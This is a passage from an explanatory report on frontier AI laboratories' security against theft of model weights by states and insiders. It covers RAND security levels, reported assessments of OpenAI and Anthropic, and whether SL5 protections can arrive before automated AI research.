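Public evidence cannot settle the first dispute, because states rarely reveal their successes or the targets they gave up on. But the pessimists' view is not a strong argument against SL5. Even if a state could eventually defeat every control in the draft, needing two recruited custodians and months of undetected copying would make each theft slower and more likely to be caught, so the state could attempt fewer of them.

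Testing and signing all new code before it runs would slow research. Suppose a researcher runs 20 short experiments in an afternoon, each based on the result of the last. If the code for each one takes two days to test and sign, the same work takes 40 days. The laboratory could approve a flexible set of tools in advance so that most experiments need no new code, but an attacker could misuse flexible tools in more ways. A company competing with others has a strong reason to postpone such restrictions until it sees clear evidence of a threat, and by then it may be too late to redesign the chips and buildings.

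### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. Free Press Journal (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies should be required to do much more.

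Anthropic objected to how the report described the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Daily Sabah and Free Press Journal attribute the scale to RAND but not the assessments. If Anthropic is right, the assessors could have missed both defences and weaknesses, so the exact rating deserves little confidence.

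Anthropic's risk report from August 2026 supports the main conclusion. By Faisal's account, Anthropic said its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that standard. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide, but little reason to understate its own defences, so the admission is better evidence than an anonymous rating. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders also gives Rosen's remark some support.

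In the August report, the company also admits that its offline monitoring does not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, as the technical blog rud.is (2026) points out. Security staff could therefore miss an insider who works outside that coverage. Anthropic also has more weights to protect than those of its public models. It told Axios that it trains and tests many exploratory models that it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

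OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are working on the problem. OpenAI called model security a priority and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and imposed strict limits on the computers used for development, as the Israeli news site ynet reported in *חשש בארה"ב*. These measures are a real sacrifice for a company under pressure to release new models, but outsiders cannot tell how much they have improved protection of the weights.

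Neither company has publicly shown that it meets SL4, let alone SL5. Nevo, an author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He also warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers who have fewer resources. A laboratory that stops at SL3 could therefore become less secure as ordinary criminals gain abilities that only states have now.

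The Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029, but OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. On the current path, SL5 will probably arrive too late for the start of automated research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The laboratories would then be running the models that states most want to steal on hardware and in buildings designed to withstand only weaker attackers.
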